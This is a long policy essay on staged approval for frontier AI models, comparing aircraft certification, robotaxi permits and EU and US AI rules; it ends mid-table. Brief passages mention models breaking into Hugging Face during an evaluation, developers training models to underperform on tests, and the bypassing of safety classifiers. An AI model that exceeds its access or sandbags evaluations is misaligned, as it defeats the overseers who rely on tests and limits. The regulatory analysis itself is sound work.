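In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, an update of its short-haul jet with engines that burned about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing was still deciding whether to design a new aircraft when American Airlines, one of its long-standing customers, ordered 260 jets from Airbus in July 2011. Within weeks Boeing committed to putting new engines on the 737, a model the FAA had first certified in 1967. This was quicker than designing a new aircraft, and it let Boeing promise that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training. Boeing agreed to take $1 million off the price of each of Southwest Airlines' aircraft if the pilots did need it.

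The larger engines sat further forward and changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

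The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 through an amended certificate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) notes that it was the 12th derivative of the original 737. FAA rules generally require a changed aircraft to meet current standards, but Boeing got an exception that let it keep an older system for alerting the crew to faults.

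Boeing did much of the checking itself. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to confirm compliance on its behalf, and by late 2016 the agency had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. Some delegation is hard to avoid, since the FAA has just over 1,300 certification staff for nearly all US civil aviation products. But the Boeing employees who did the checking worked for a company with a delivery schedule to meet. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, a culture of concealment and conflicts of interest in this arrangement among the main factors the committee identified.

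On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a malfunction and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A few weeks later, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA, which knew the aircraft best and had estimated the risk, was among the last to ground it, on 13 March. US airlines could not fly it again until November 2020.

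Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's Democratic staff reply in their report that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the regulations are at fault. However, Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS. A stricter standard would not have helped much if the people applying it had the wrong facts. Inadequate rules and misinformed regulators are both concerns for AI, where developers know far more about their models than any evaluator does.

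Congress reformed certification in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical systems and the assumptions they make about pilots' reactions. The FAA approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The agency must also check the riskiest new features itself before it delegates them. After a two-year deadline, any newly certified airliner would also need a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline. Boeing warned that it might cancel one of them, and in December 2022 Congress exempted both, on condition that Boeing add other safety features. The exemption may have been reasonable on the merits, but it shows how quickly a deadline comes under pressure when one of two big manufacturers has a product that would miss it.

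The next failure was in production. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The FAA grounded the affected aircraft and took the unusual step of limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month until it was satisfied with the factory's quality. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. It also let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates itself, in alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. A regulator can therefore also use stages to restore trust after a failure.

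### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards

American carmakers can sell an ordinary new model without prior safety approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for brakes, lights, crash protection and other features, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply. NHTSA later tests some of them, investigates defects and can order a recall. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and approval in one member country is valid in the others.

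Self-certification gets products out sooner, but the regulator may take years to reach its own view. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, certified that its vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the US standards. According to Just Auto, NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022. Zoox applied for an exemption in June 2025, and NHTSA closed the investigation only when it granted one. It then required Zoox to remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met all the standards.

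The US system also fails to cover the new risk, because no federal standard sets how well software must drive. Claims Journal's *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (2025) points out that a fully self-driving vehicle needs no approval from NHTSA if it has the required human controls. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has mostly used adapted ordinary cars with steering wheels, so it has needed no exemption however many it runs. Zoox did need one, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. An AI rule could easily make the same mistake by using a visible feature of a model, such as its size, as a stand-in for what it can do.

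To make up for the lack of an approval step, NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Before that, it learned of them from the press, the police or companies that chose to contact it (NHTSA, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026). The agency has also started work on its first performance standards for automated driving.

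Europe's rules for cars that park themselves in car parks include tests of the driving itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these cars to 30 kilometres an hour and requires them to avoid all collisions with obstacles and people in their path. Testers place the smallest object the system claims to detect behind a bend, on a ramp or in the middle of a parking space. The approval authority sets the pass mark and can ask for more scenarios, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to build a system that passes only the published tests. This kind of testing is practical only because a car park presents a limited range of situations.

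### Limits on the number of vehicles

Both systems let a manufacturer sell a limited number of vehicles that don't meet the ordinary rules. This exposure cap limits the harm to a small fleet if the regulator has misjudged the vehicle.

In the US, NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year from safety standards, for two years at a time. (Small manufacturers in financial hardship have a separate route.) The applicant usually has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. On 30 July 2026, Zoox received such an exemption from parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers and rear visibility. It can deploy up to 5,000 vehicles over the two years.

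Within the cap, NHTSA now grants permission in stages. It used to fix the conditions of an exemption for the vehicle's whole life, but found this impractical for software that keeps improving. Under NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, a company starts with an "operational authorization" that can limit where and how its vehicles run, and can later apply to add places or capabilities. NHTSA can end the exemption if it no longer serves the public interest or if the company obtained it with false or misleading information.

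The change was overdue. General Motors (GM) asked in 2018 to deploy up to 2,500 cars a year without steering wheels, withdrew the request in 2020, tried again in 2022 and withdrew again in 2024. Ford applied in 2021 and gave up in 2023. A regulator that takes years to answer has in effect refused, without having to give reasons or publish the evidence. An AI rule with an exposure cap should also set a deadline for decisions.

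The US limit had not changed by the end of July 2026, despite years of attempts in Congress to raise it. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have allowed 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 after that, but the Senate never passed it. The limit would have risen on schedule regardless of how well the earlier vehicles had performed. A more recent draft would raise the limit from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year and allow five-year exemptions, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*.

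Agreement has been hard to reach. Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, reported that a House panel advanced a separate bill on self-driving cars by only 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, described more progress on trucks. In May, a committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill that would require manufacturers of self-driving trucks to present a safety case, a documented argument that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported in July that the House would not take up the highway bill until after its August recess.

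The European limit is 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. The European Commission planned in 2022 to have rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, the European Commission (2025) moved this to 2025 for self-parking cars and 2026 for everything else. In March 2026 it lifted the limit only for self-parking cars, together with the extra tests described above. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), which brings such cars into the ordinary approval rules, appeared in June. Those measures left the cap in place for robotaxis.

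The Commission started with slow driving in car parks, where a mistake does the least damage, and raised the testing requirements when it removed the cap. The same order would suit an AI rule. A regulator could lift a limit on the number of users for, say, translation and writing well before lifting the one for agents that run unattended on company networks.

The US cap applies to each manufacturer, so a company can't raise its limit by launching a second model. The European cap applies to each vehicle type, which in principle allows a company with three types to register 4,500 vehicles a year. AI developers release many versions of their models, so a cap per model would be easy to avoid.

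### California's three permits

Federal rules barely cover driving, so the states regulate it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits, which a robotaxi company normally gets in order.

| Permit | What the company may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Test on public roads with a trained person ready to take over | $5 million of insurance or equivalent; crash reports within ten days; yearly reports of when the software or the driver ended automated driving |
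| Driverless testing | Test with nobody at the wheel | A remote link to the vehicle, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, notice to local authorities |
| Deployment | Offer the vehicle or service to the public | Certification that the vehicle is safe for public roads, within stated areas, speeds and weather |

In early 2025 about 30 companies held the first permit, around half a dozen held the second and three held the third. As with drugs, most candidates drop out without anyone refusing them. A company needs new approval from the DMV to operate in new areas or at higher speeds. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them.

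The steps have relied heavily on the company's own statement that it is ready. In 2025 the DMV proposed also requiring at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Those distances would expose frequent faults, but they are far too short to show that a car is safer than a human driver, which takes many millions of miles.

### Waymo and Cruise

On 10 August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and GM's subsidiary Cruise to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. Within three months, Cruise had stopped driverless operations everywhere.

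A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed. Regulators can thus also use an exposure cap as a milder response to bad news than a ban.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

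Cruise's staff met the DMV the next day. The DMV says the video they showed ended with the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had intended to play all of it to regulators but had trouble with the internet connection, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. By both the DMV's account and the law firm's, the officials responsible for the permit left the meeting without knowing about the dragging. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted it.

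The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in every other city. It later paid a $500,000 criminal fine over the false report, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more than the fine did, which suggests that an AI regulator with small fines could still get honest reports if it had a real power to suspend.

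Waymo kept its permits throughout. It had offered driverless rides to the public since 2020 in the Phoenix area, where the roads are wide and the weather is usually dry. It opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November, but didn't begin taking ordinary passengers on motorways until late 2025. It generally started each step with its own employees, then invited a limited group of riders.

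Waymo's published comparison covers 96 million driverless miles through June 2025. Its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 80 percent fewer with any injury. Waymo did the calculation itself but publishes the underlying data. Swiss Re, an insurer that worked with Waymo, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. Deaths still can't be usefully compared, because American drivers cause only about one per 80 million miles.

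A fleet with a good average safety record can still have a specific failure that every car shares. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported new cases after an earlier update. The following month a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says it contacted NHTSA the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo kept operating.

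Honesty was only part of the reason Waymo survived and Cruise failed. Waymo had also been working on robotaxis for longer, and none of its cars had dragged a person down a street. But the DMV could treat the two companies differently only because it issued permits to each of them and received reports about each. With only a general rule for robotaxis, it would have had to stop both or neither.

### Devices a drafter can borrow

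**Earned extensions** depend on counting some kind of event. The AI equivalent of an engine shutdown would be an event that happens fairly often, does little harm by itself and comes before the disasters people worry about. Candidates include an agent using a password it wasn't given, or a user getting past a safeguard against helping with weapons. A rule could allow longer unattended work, or more customers, once the rate of such events has stayed below a set level. The weak point is reporting, because a developer may be the only one with the logs and can expand sooner if it records fewer incidents. An airline, by contrast, can't easily hide an engine shutdown over the Atlantic. An outside evaluator would need to see the developer's logs, and a developer that concealed incidents would have to lose its permission.

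**A cap on units** has to work differently for software, because one model can serve millions of people at once. The cap could limit customers, agents running at the same time or the computing power that serves the model, and it should apply to the developer as a whole. Caps also give rivals less reason to rush. If the first company approved may serve only a limited number of customers for a few months, it can't take the whole market in that time. This works only if the cap covers every company with a comparable product, which the US cap on robotaxis does not do.

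**Approval of changes** should depend on how much a model has changed in total since its last full review. Each 737 derivative differed only modestly from the one before, but after fifty years the aircraft had new engines, new software and an old alerting system. A developer that updates its model every two weeks could change it a great deal in one year. Rules could let developers make small updates by giving notice, but require a full review after a certain period, or once the model's scores on dangerous tasks have risen by a set amount since the last full review.

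**Grounding a whole type** would be easier with AI than with aircraft, at least while the developer keeps the weights, because the developer can switch a model off everywhere within minutes. Users will object less if the last approved version stays available, just as airlines still had other aircraft when the Boeing 737 MAX stopped flying. Getting a regulator to act after the first accident is harder. The FAA had an estimate of 15 further crashes and still waited to ground the MAX. A rule could make suspension automatic once the regulator's own risk estimate passes a set level, unless a named official publishes the reasons for letting the model run.

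## Deciding what needs approval, and when

A drug regulator approves a molecule for a stated use, and an aviation regulator approves a design, a factory and each aircraft. An AI rule needs its own definition of what is being approved, because one trained model can be released in several forms with very different risks. The drafter also has to decide which developers the rule covers, which steps need approval, and which later changes need it again.

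### What the regulator approves

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier found one, an older and weaker model answered instead. Mythos 5 lacked the hacking safeguards, and only a small group of vetted security teams and infrastructure companies could use it. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would keep the hacking safeguards and drop the biological ones.

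Suppose a rule forbids any release that would give criminals substantial new help with hacking. The outcome depends on what the regulator approves.

| Thing approved | Fable 5, for anyone | Mythos 5, for vetted defenders |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Fails | Fails |
| The model with its safeguards | Passes, if the classifiers work | Fails |
| The product: model, safeguards and permitted users | Passes, if the classifiers work | Passes, if the vetting works |
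| The developer | Depends on the company's general practices | Same answer as for Fable 5 |

The US government met this problem on 12 June, three days after the release, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had never had those safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that the department appeared to be treating a model itself as a controlled item for the first time, whereas an earlier rule had covered only the weights.

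On 26 June the department exempted trusted partners using Mythos 5 but not users of Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. After stopping the model, the government had accepted a list of users for one version and an extra safeguard for the other.

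A permission for a model that runs on the developer's servers should describe the weights, safeguards, tools and permitted users together. The regulator should assess the bare model instead where company staff may work without the public safeguards, or where someone could download or steal the weights and so get them without the classifiers. Duties such as security and honest reporting are best placed on the developer rather than on each release, since they don't change from one release to the next.

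Thousands of other companies build applications on the same few models, and their choices also affect the risk. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that these companies often lack the expertise and inside information to test a model as thoroughly as its developer can. Approving every application would overwhelm any regulator. It is more practical to approve the configurations that the developer sells and to limit what customers may build on them as a condition of approval.

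### Who the rule covers

Most frontier AI laws start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), Anthropic proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares how other rules set their thresholds.

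| Rule | Threshold for the model | Threshold for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU | None |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million in revenue |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | None |
| Michigan's HB 4668, still a bill | $5 million of compute | $100 million of compute in 12 months |
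| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 operations | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |

A threshold of 10^26 operations covers far fewer models than one of 10^25. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above 10^26, all from xAI and OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those estimates, California's law would not have covered the developer whose models the government stopped a month later. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the estimates may be too low, and a regulator would need the actual figures.

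A developer can estimate **training compute** before training starts, and large training runs are hard to hide because they need large data centres. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it gets less accurate with time. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10^25 operations today would fall below a 10^25 threshold after two years. A developer can get under the threshold sooner by distilling a stronger model, or by using less compute in training and more when the model answers questions. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model, New York's legislators tried adding a separate threshold for distilled models, then dropped it. CSIS notes that naming one technique would have left out small, powerful models built in other ways.

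A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As training runs grow, ordinary models cross it, and the regulator spends its time on products that are years behind the frontier.

A rule based on **revenue** exempts start-ups, but revenue usually arrives after release. A company that keeps its best model for its own research has no sales from it, and one that gives away its weights may earn very little. A corporate group can also book its sales in an affiliate that trains no models.

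**Research spending** is a sensible alternative to revenue as a threshold because it would cover a company that doesn't release its model. But a company could use accounting to stay below the threshold, by describing a data centre as general infrastructure or dividing its research among subsidiaries, so the rule should define the spending closely and count it across the whole corporate group. Dollar thresholds also fall behind as the industry grows. Anthropic would adjust its proposed revenue threshold for inflation, but AI spending grows much faster than inflation.

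Anthropic's proposal would cover only large models from large companies, so a small company would be exempt however dangerous its model was. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

**Tested capability** is the measure closest to what the rule is about, but the regulator can't know which developers are above the threshold until somebody has tested their models. A developer that expects to be just above it has a reason to test less thoroughly, or to train its model to do badly on known tests. Tests also become less useful as models master them. Anthropic leaves a capability threshold for later.

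Because these weaknesses differ, the thresholds work better in sequence. A compute threshold can determine who has to notify the regulator and run tests, and the test results can determine who needs permission. Revenue and spending thresholds can then reduce the paperwork for small firms without exempting a dangerous model. The regulator also needs the power to designate models that the thresholds miss. The EU already has parts of this system. Under the rules in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must report within two weeks that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 operations, and may argue that the model isn't among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

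### Where the gates stand

A later gate gives the regulator more evidence, because more people have used the model, but by then some harms may already have happened.

| Gate before | Harms it comes too late to prevent |
|---|---|
| Training | Harm from models that already exist |
| Internal deployment | Theft of the weights during training; accidents during training or early tests |
| Limited release | Damage by agents working inside the company; use of the model to speed up its successor |
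| General release | Misuse by vetted users, or leaks through them |
| Publication of weights | Misuse through the developer's own service; copying by distillation |

Before **training**, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so a regulator could judge only the plan, the security around the weights and the record of the previous model. The EU asks for notice at this stage. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* reports that developers should estimate compute before the main training run and notify the EU's AI Office if it will pass the threshold. Notice is probably enough for most runs. A regulator could reserve a veto for a developer that can't protect its weights or hasn't fixed serious failures in its last model.

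An approval rule should define **internal deployment** to include any run in which a new model can reach outside networks, even a test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so approval required only after testing would have come too late. European law covers some internal use, because the European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps to build its successor may fall outside that definition, and limits on such research need separate rules. Anthropic's June framework would cover the riskiest internal models in a report every six months, which could come long after staff start using them.

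**Limited release** can have a lighter check, since the developer knows the users and can cut them off. The regulator mostly needs to know how the developer chose the users and how well those users protect their access. **General release** is the stage most people have in mind when they propose an FDA for AI. Requiring approval at this stage can still prevent misuse by the public, but it does nothing about a model that is already dangerous inside the company.

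**Publishing the weights** is different because no later decision can correct a mistake. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after releasing it and put a repaired version back less than three weeks later. If it had published the weights on 9 June, it could have done neither. Classifiers run separately on the developer's servers, so people who download the weights can run the model without classifiers. They can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't see what they do with it, and the copies may become more dangerous as people find better ways to use them.

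The test before publishing a model's weights should therefore be harder than the one for general release. Evaluators should test the weights after trying to remove their safeguards and improve their dangerous skills, as a capable attacker would, and leave a margin for methods nobody has found yet. A period of general release before publication would reveal some problems while the developer could still react. Similarly, European law exempts open-source models from some duties because they help research and transparency, but not if they fall into its strictest risk tier.

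Refusing permission to publish a model's weights does less good when equally capable weights are already available, including from abroad, so the regulator should consider how much publication would add to what is already available. Theft causes the same loss of control as publication, and weights can be stolen from the start of training, so checking security only before publication is too late.

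### When an update needs fresh approval

Developers update models far more often than they train new ones from scratch, and European guidance on general-purpose AI (GPAI) treats the original developer's updates differently from modifications by others. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original developer builds on the same large training run remains the same model. Another company that modifies it may become responsible for a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this threshold is meant to indicate a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to put a company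 in the strictest tier.

The one-third rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it would be a poor test of whether a change is dangerous, because training a model to stop refusing can take a tiny fraction of its original training compute, and switching off a classifier takes none.

The EU's voluntary code for developers handles this better. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask a developer to update its risk report when a model's abilities, behaviour or access change materially. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get the update. Four kinds of update matter most:

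- **Fine-tuning**, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can add a dangerous skill. It can also weaken the model's refusals without anyone intending it.
- **New tools** can turn advice into action. A model that could only write an attack program can run it once it has a computer and a network connection.
- **Weaker safeguards** may look like an improvement to customers. Anthropic planned to narrow Fable 5's biology classifier because it blocked many harmless questions, and a regulator would want to know whether the narrower one still stopped the dangerous ones.
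- **More computing at use** lets the model work longer on a problem or try more solutions. A model that passes a test with an hour of computing might fail it with a hundred.

The code leaves the developer to judge what counts as "materially". Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) looked for a more exact answer in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service. They found no objective point at which a changed model becomes a new one, so the law has to set the cut-off. A regulator can measure the change directly, by comparing the two versions' abilities or their answers to the same questions, or it can use stand-ins that are easier to measure, such as the amount of extra training. The stand-ins are useful only if experiments show that they predict changes in behaviour.

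Anthropic's framework would require a new public report when a model on general release is materially more capable than any the developer has deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. The requirement would apply if Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to everyone, even though it has the same weights as Fable 5. But it could miss a series of small changes that add up to a large one, as happened with the Boeing 737.

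A workable test would compare each update with the version that last passed a full review. The developer would need fresh approval if any of these were true:

1. The model's score on a test of dangerous ability has risen by more than a margin set in advance. Evaluators should run this test with the safeguards off, and with the best tools and the most computing power that customers can use.
2. Testers get past the safeguards more often than at the last review, by more than a set margin, or the developer has removed or narrowed a safeguard against a serious risk.
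3. The model gets a new kind of access, such as permission to run code on outside networks, or the developer opens it to a new group of users.
4. Six months have passed since the last full review.

Suppose a model solved 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks when it was approved, the margin is 5 percentage points, and each monthly update adds 3 points. No update would ever need approval if its score were compared with the previous month's, but the second would if compared with the approved version's, because the score would have reached 26 percent.

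Developers should be able to tighten safeguards immediately and tell the regulator afterwards. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocked more coding requests that were harmless, which annoyed customers but didn't justify a delay. The regulator could also approve some changes in advance, as the EU's AI Act does for certain high-risk systems. Advance approval would suit a planned increase in computing power, which evaluators can test beforehand. It suits further training less well, because Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers will soon be able to predict its effects.

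Most updates would need only automated tests, which the EU code already expects at set points in a model's life. The regulator will have to replace each test before a model solves nearly every task in it, because after that the model's score can't rise by the 5-point margin, whatever the developer does.

### The case that approval fits AI poorly

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. The veto gives firms a reason to test thoroughly and behave well, because their future profits depend on the next approval. In 2024 they thought frontier AI might not yet meet the conditions for such a system. They raised several objections, and the events of 2026 bear on all of them.

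The **product is hard to define**. Because models keep changing, evidence about one version may not apply to another. The case of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that this difficulty is manageable. Anthropic gave each configuration a name and its own conditions, and the government later treated them separately. While a developer hosts the model, it knows which version each customer used, and Anthropic now keeps records of all use of its most capable models for 30 days. Carpenter and Ezell themselves say that the law helped define what counts as a new drug. It could do the same for models, though any definition will be somewhat arbitrary.

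The second objection is **deep uncertainty**. Drug regulators know most of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they happen. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some AI harms, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the period before the 2008 crisis, when tests of financial institutions didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

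Since then, hacking has become easier to measure. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in Windows. But measuring a capability doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. The government considered the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards serious enough to restrict the model, while Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from China, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed scale for how serious such a bypass is, and has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Loss of control is even harder to measure, so the objection remains strong there, and it is a reason to prefer small early stages over a single decision based on laboratory tests.

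Third, **the harms can spread** beyond the product and the country. Keeping a failed drug off the market contains its harms, but someone can still steal an unreleased model, and a developer in a country with weaker rules can build a similar one. This objection has held up best. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distil its models, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. An approval rule can still control a hosted model, as the worldwide shutdown in June showed, but some models are beyond its reach.

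Carpenter and Ezell also doubted that a regulator could learn enough about models or enforce its rules well enough. Developers share little about their models, and even the FDA has trouble getting companies to complete the studies they owe it. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 31 percent of the post-approval studies they had promised. The number of frontier developers has turned out to be manageable, at least in the US. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. These agreements are voluntary, so they let the government test the models but give it no right to block their release.

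Carpenter and Ezell think approval could work if a few identifiable firms build the most capable models, regulators can detect large training runs and check the tests, and evaluators agree on better measures of risk. Countries would also need similar minimum rules. They expect lighter rules to help create these conditions. US drug regulation also developed in stages. The government began inspecting drugs in 1906, added review before sale in the 1930s, and required proof that drugs work only in 1962.

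AI law has partly followed that path. California and New York now require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the EU requires them to assess risks, but none of these laws requires a regulator's approval before each release. In June 2026 the US government used a veto anyway, without an agreed test. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The government also had voluntary testing, but no rule connected it to the veto, so a developer could not know beforehand what evidence would be enough.

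Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning step by step has a weakness, because a severe enough disaster may leave no chance to apply the lesson. This is a good reason to put the first firm veto before developers publish a model's weights, since publication can't be undone. Regulators can start with lighter rules for hosted models, as long as someone can still switch the models off.

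## Setting the size, length and evidence of each stage

A regulator that approves the release of a hosted model in stages has to choose how many users each stage may have, how long it lasts, and how many incidents will end it. Simple statistics can supply several of these numbers. The others depend on tests of the model itself, and in 2026 those tests still missed serious problems.

### What a clean record proves

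Suppose people have used a new model n times without a serious incident. The true incident rate, p, could still be above zero. If every use carries the same independent risk, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible rate to be the one at which this chance is 5 percent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the highest plausible rate is about 3/n.

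By the rule of three, a regulator who sees 3,000 uses without an incident can be 95 percent confident that the true incident rate is below 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. For 99 percent confidence, the bound rises to 4.6 in 3,000. Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

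A record without incidents is good evidence of safety only if the monitoring was thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients were studied and for how long. The formula can account for incidents that monitoring misses. If monitoring catches only half of all incidents, the upper bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

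In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars do no worse on that measure.

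Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached the first of those distances, with 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. But the company says it still hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Its total also combines many software versions, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. This makes the total weaker evidence about the current software.

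### From miles to account-months

A convenient unit for an AI model is the account-month, which is one customer account using the model for one month. The rule also has to define a serious incident before the first stage starts. The definition could cover an agent damaging a computer system that its user had no right to access, or a crime in which the model gave help the criminal couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

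Suppose the regulator wants to show that serious incidents occur less than once per 10,000 account-months. By the rule of three, this takes 30,000 account-months without a serious incident. The developer could run the model for 30 months with 1,000 accounts, or for one month with 30,000.

A stage with 1,000 customers for 30 months and a stage with 30,000 customers for one month are equal in the formula but not in practice. A model is usually obsolete well before 30 months have passed. A single month leaves little time for slow harms to develop or for criminals to learn what the model can do, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, 30,000 customers have it instead of 1,000.

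Requiring zero incidents also rejects many acceptable models. A model whose true rate is a third of the limit averages one incident in 30,000 account-months and has only a 37 percent chance of having none. The regulator can instead allow a few incidents and require more account-months of use. Every row of this table gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

| Incidents permitted | Account-months needed | Chance that a model at a third of the limit passes |
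|---|---|---|
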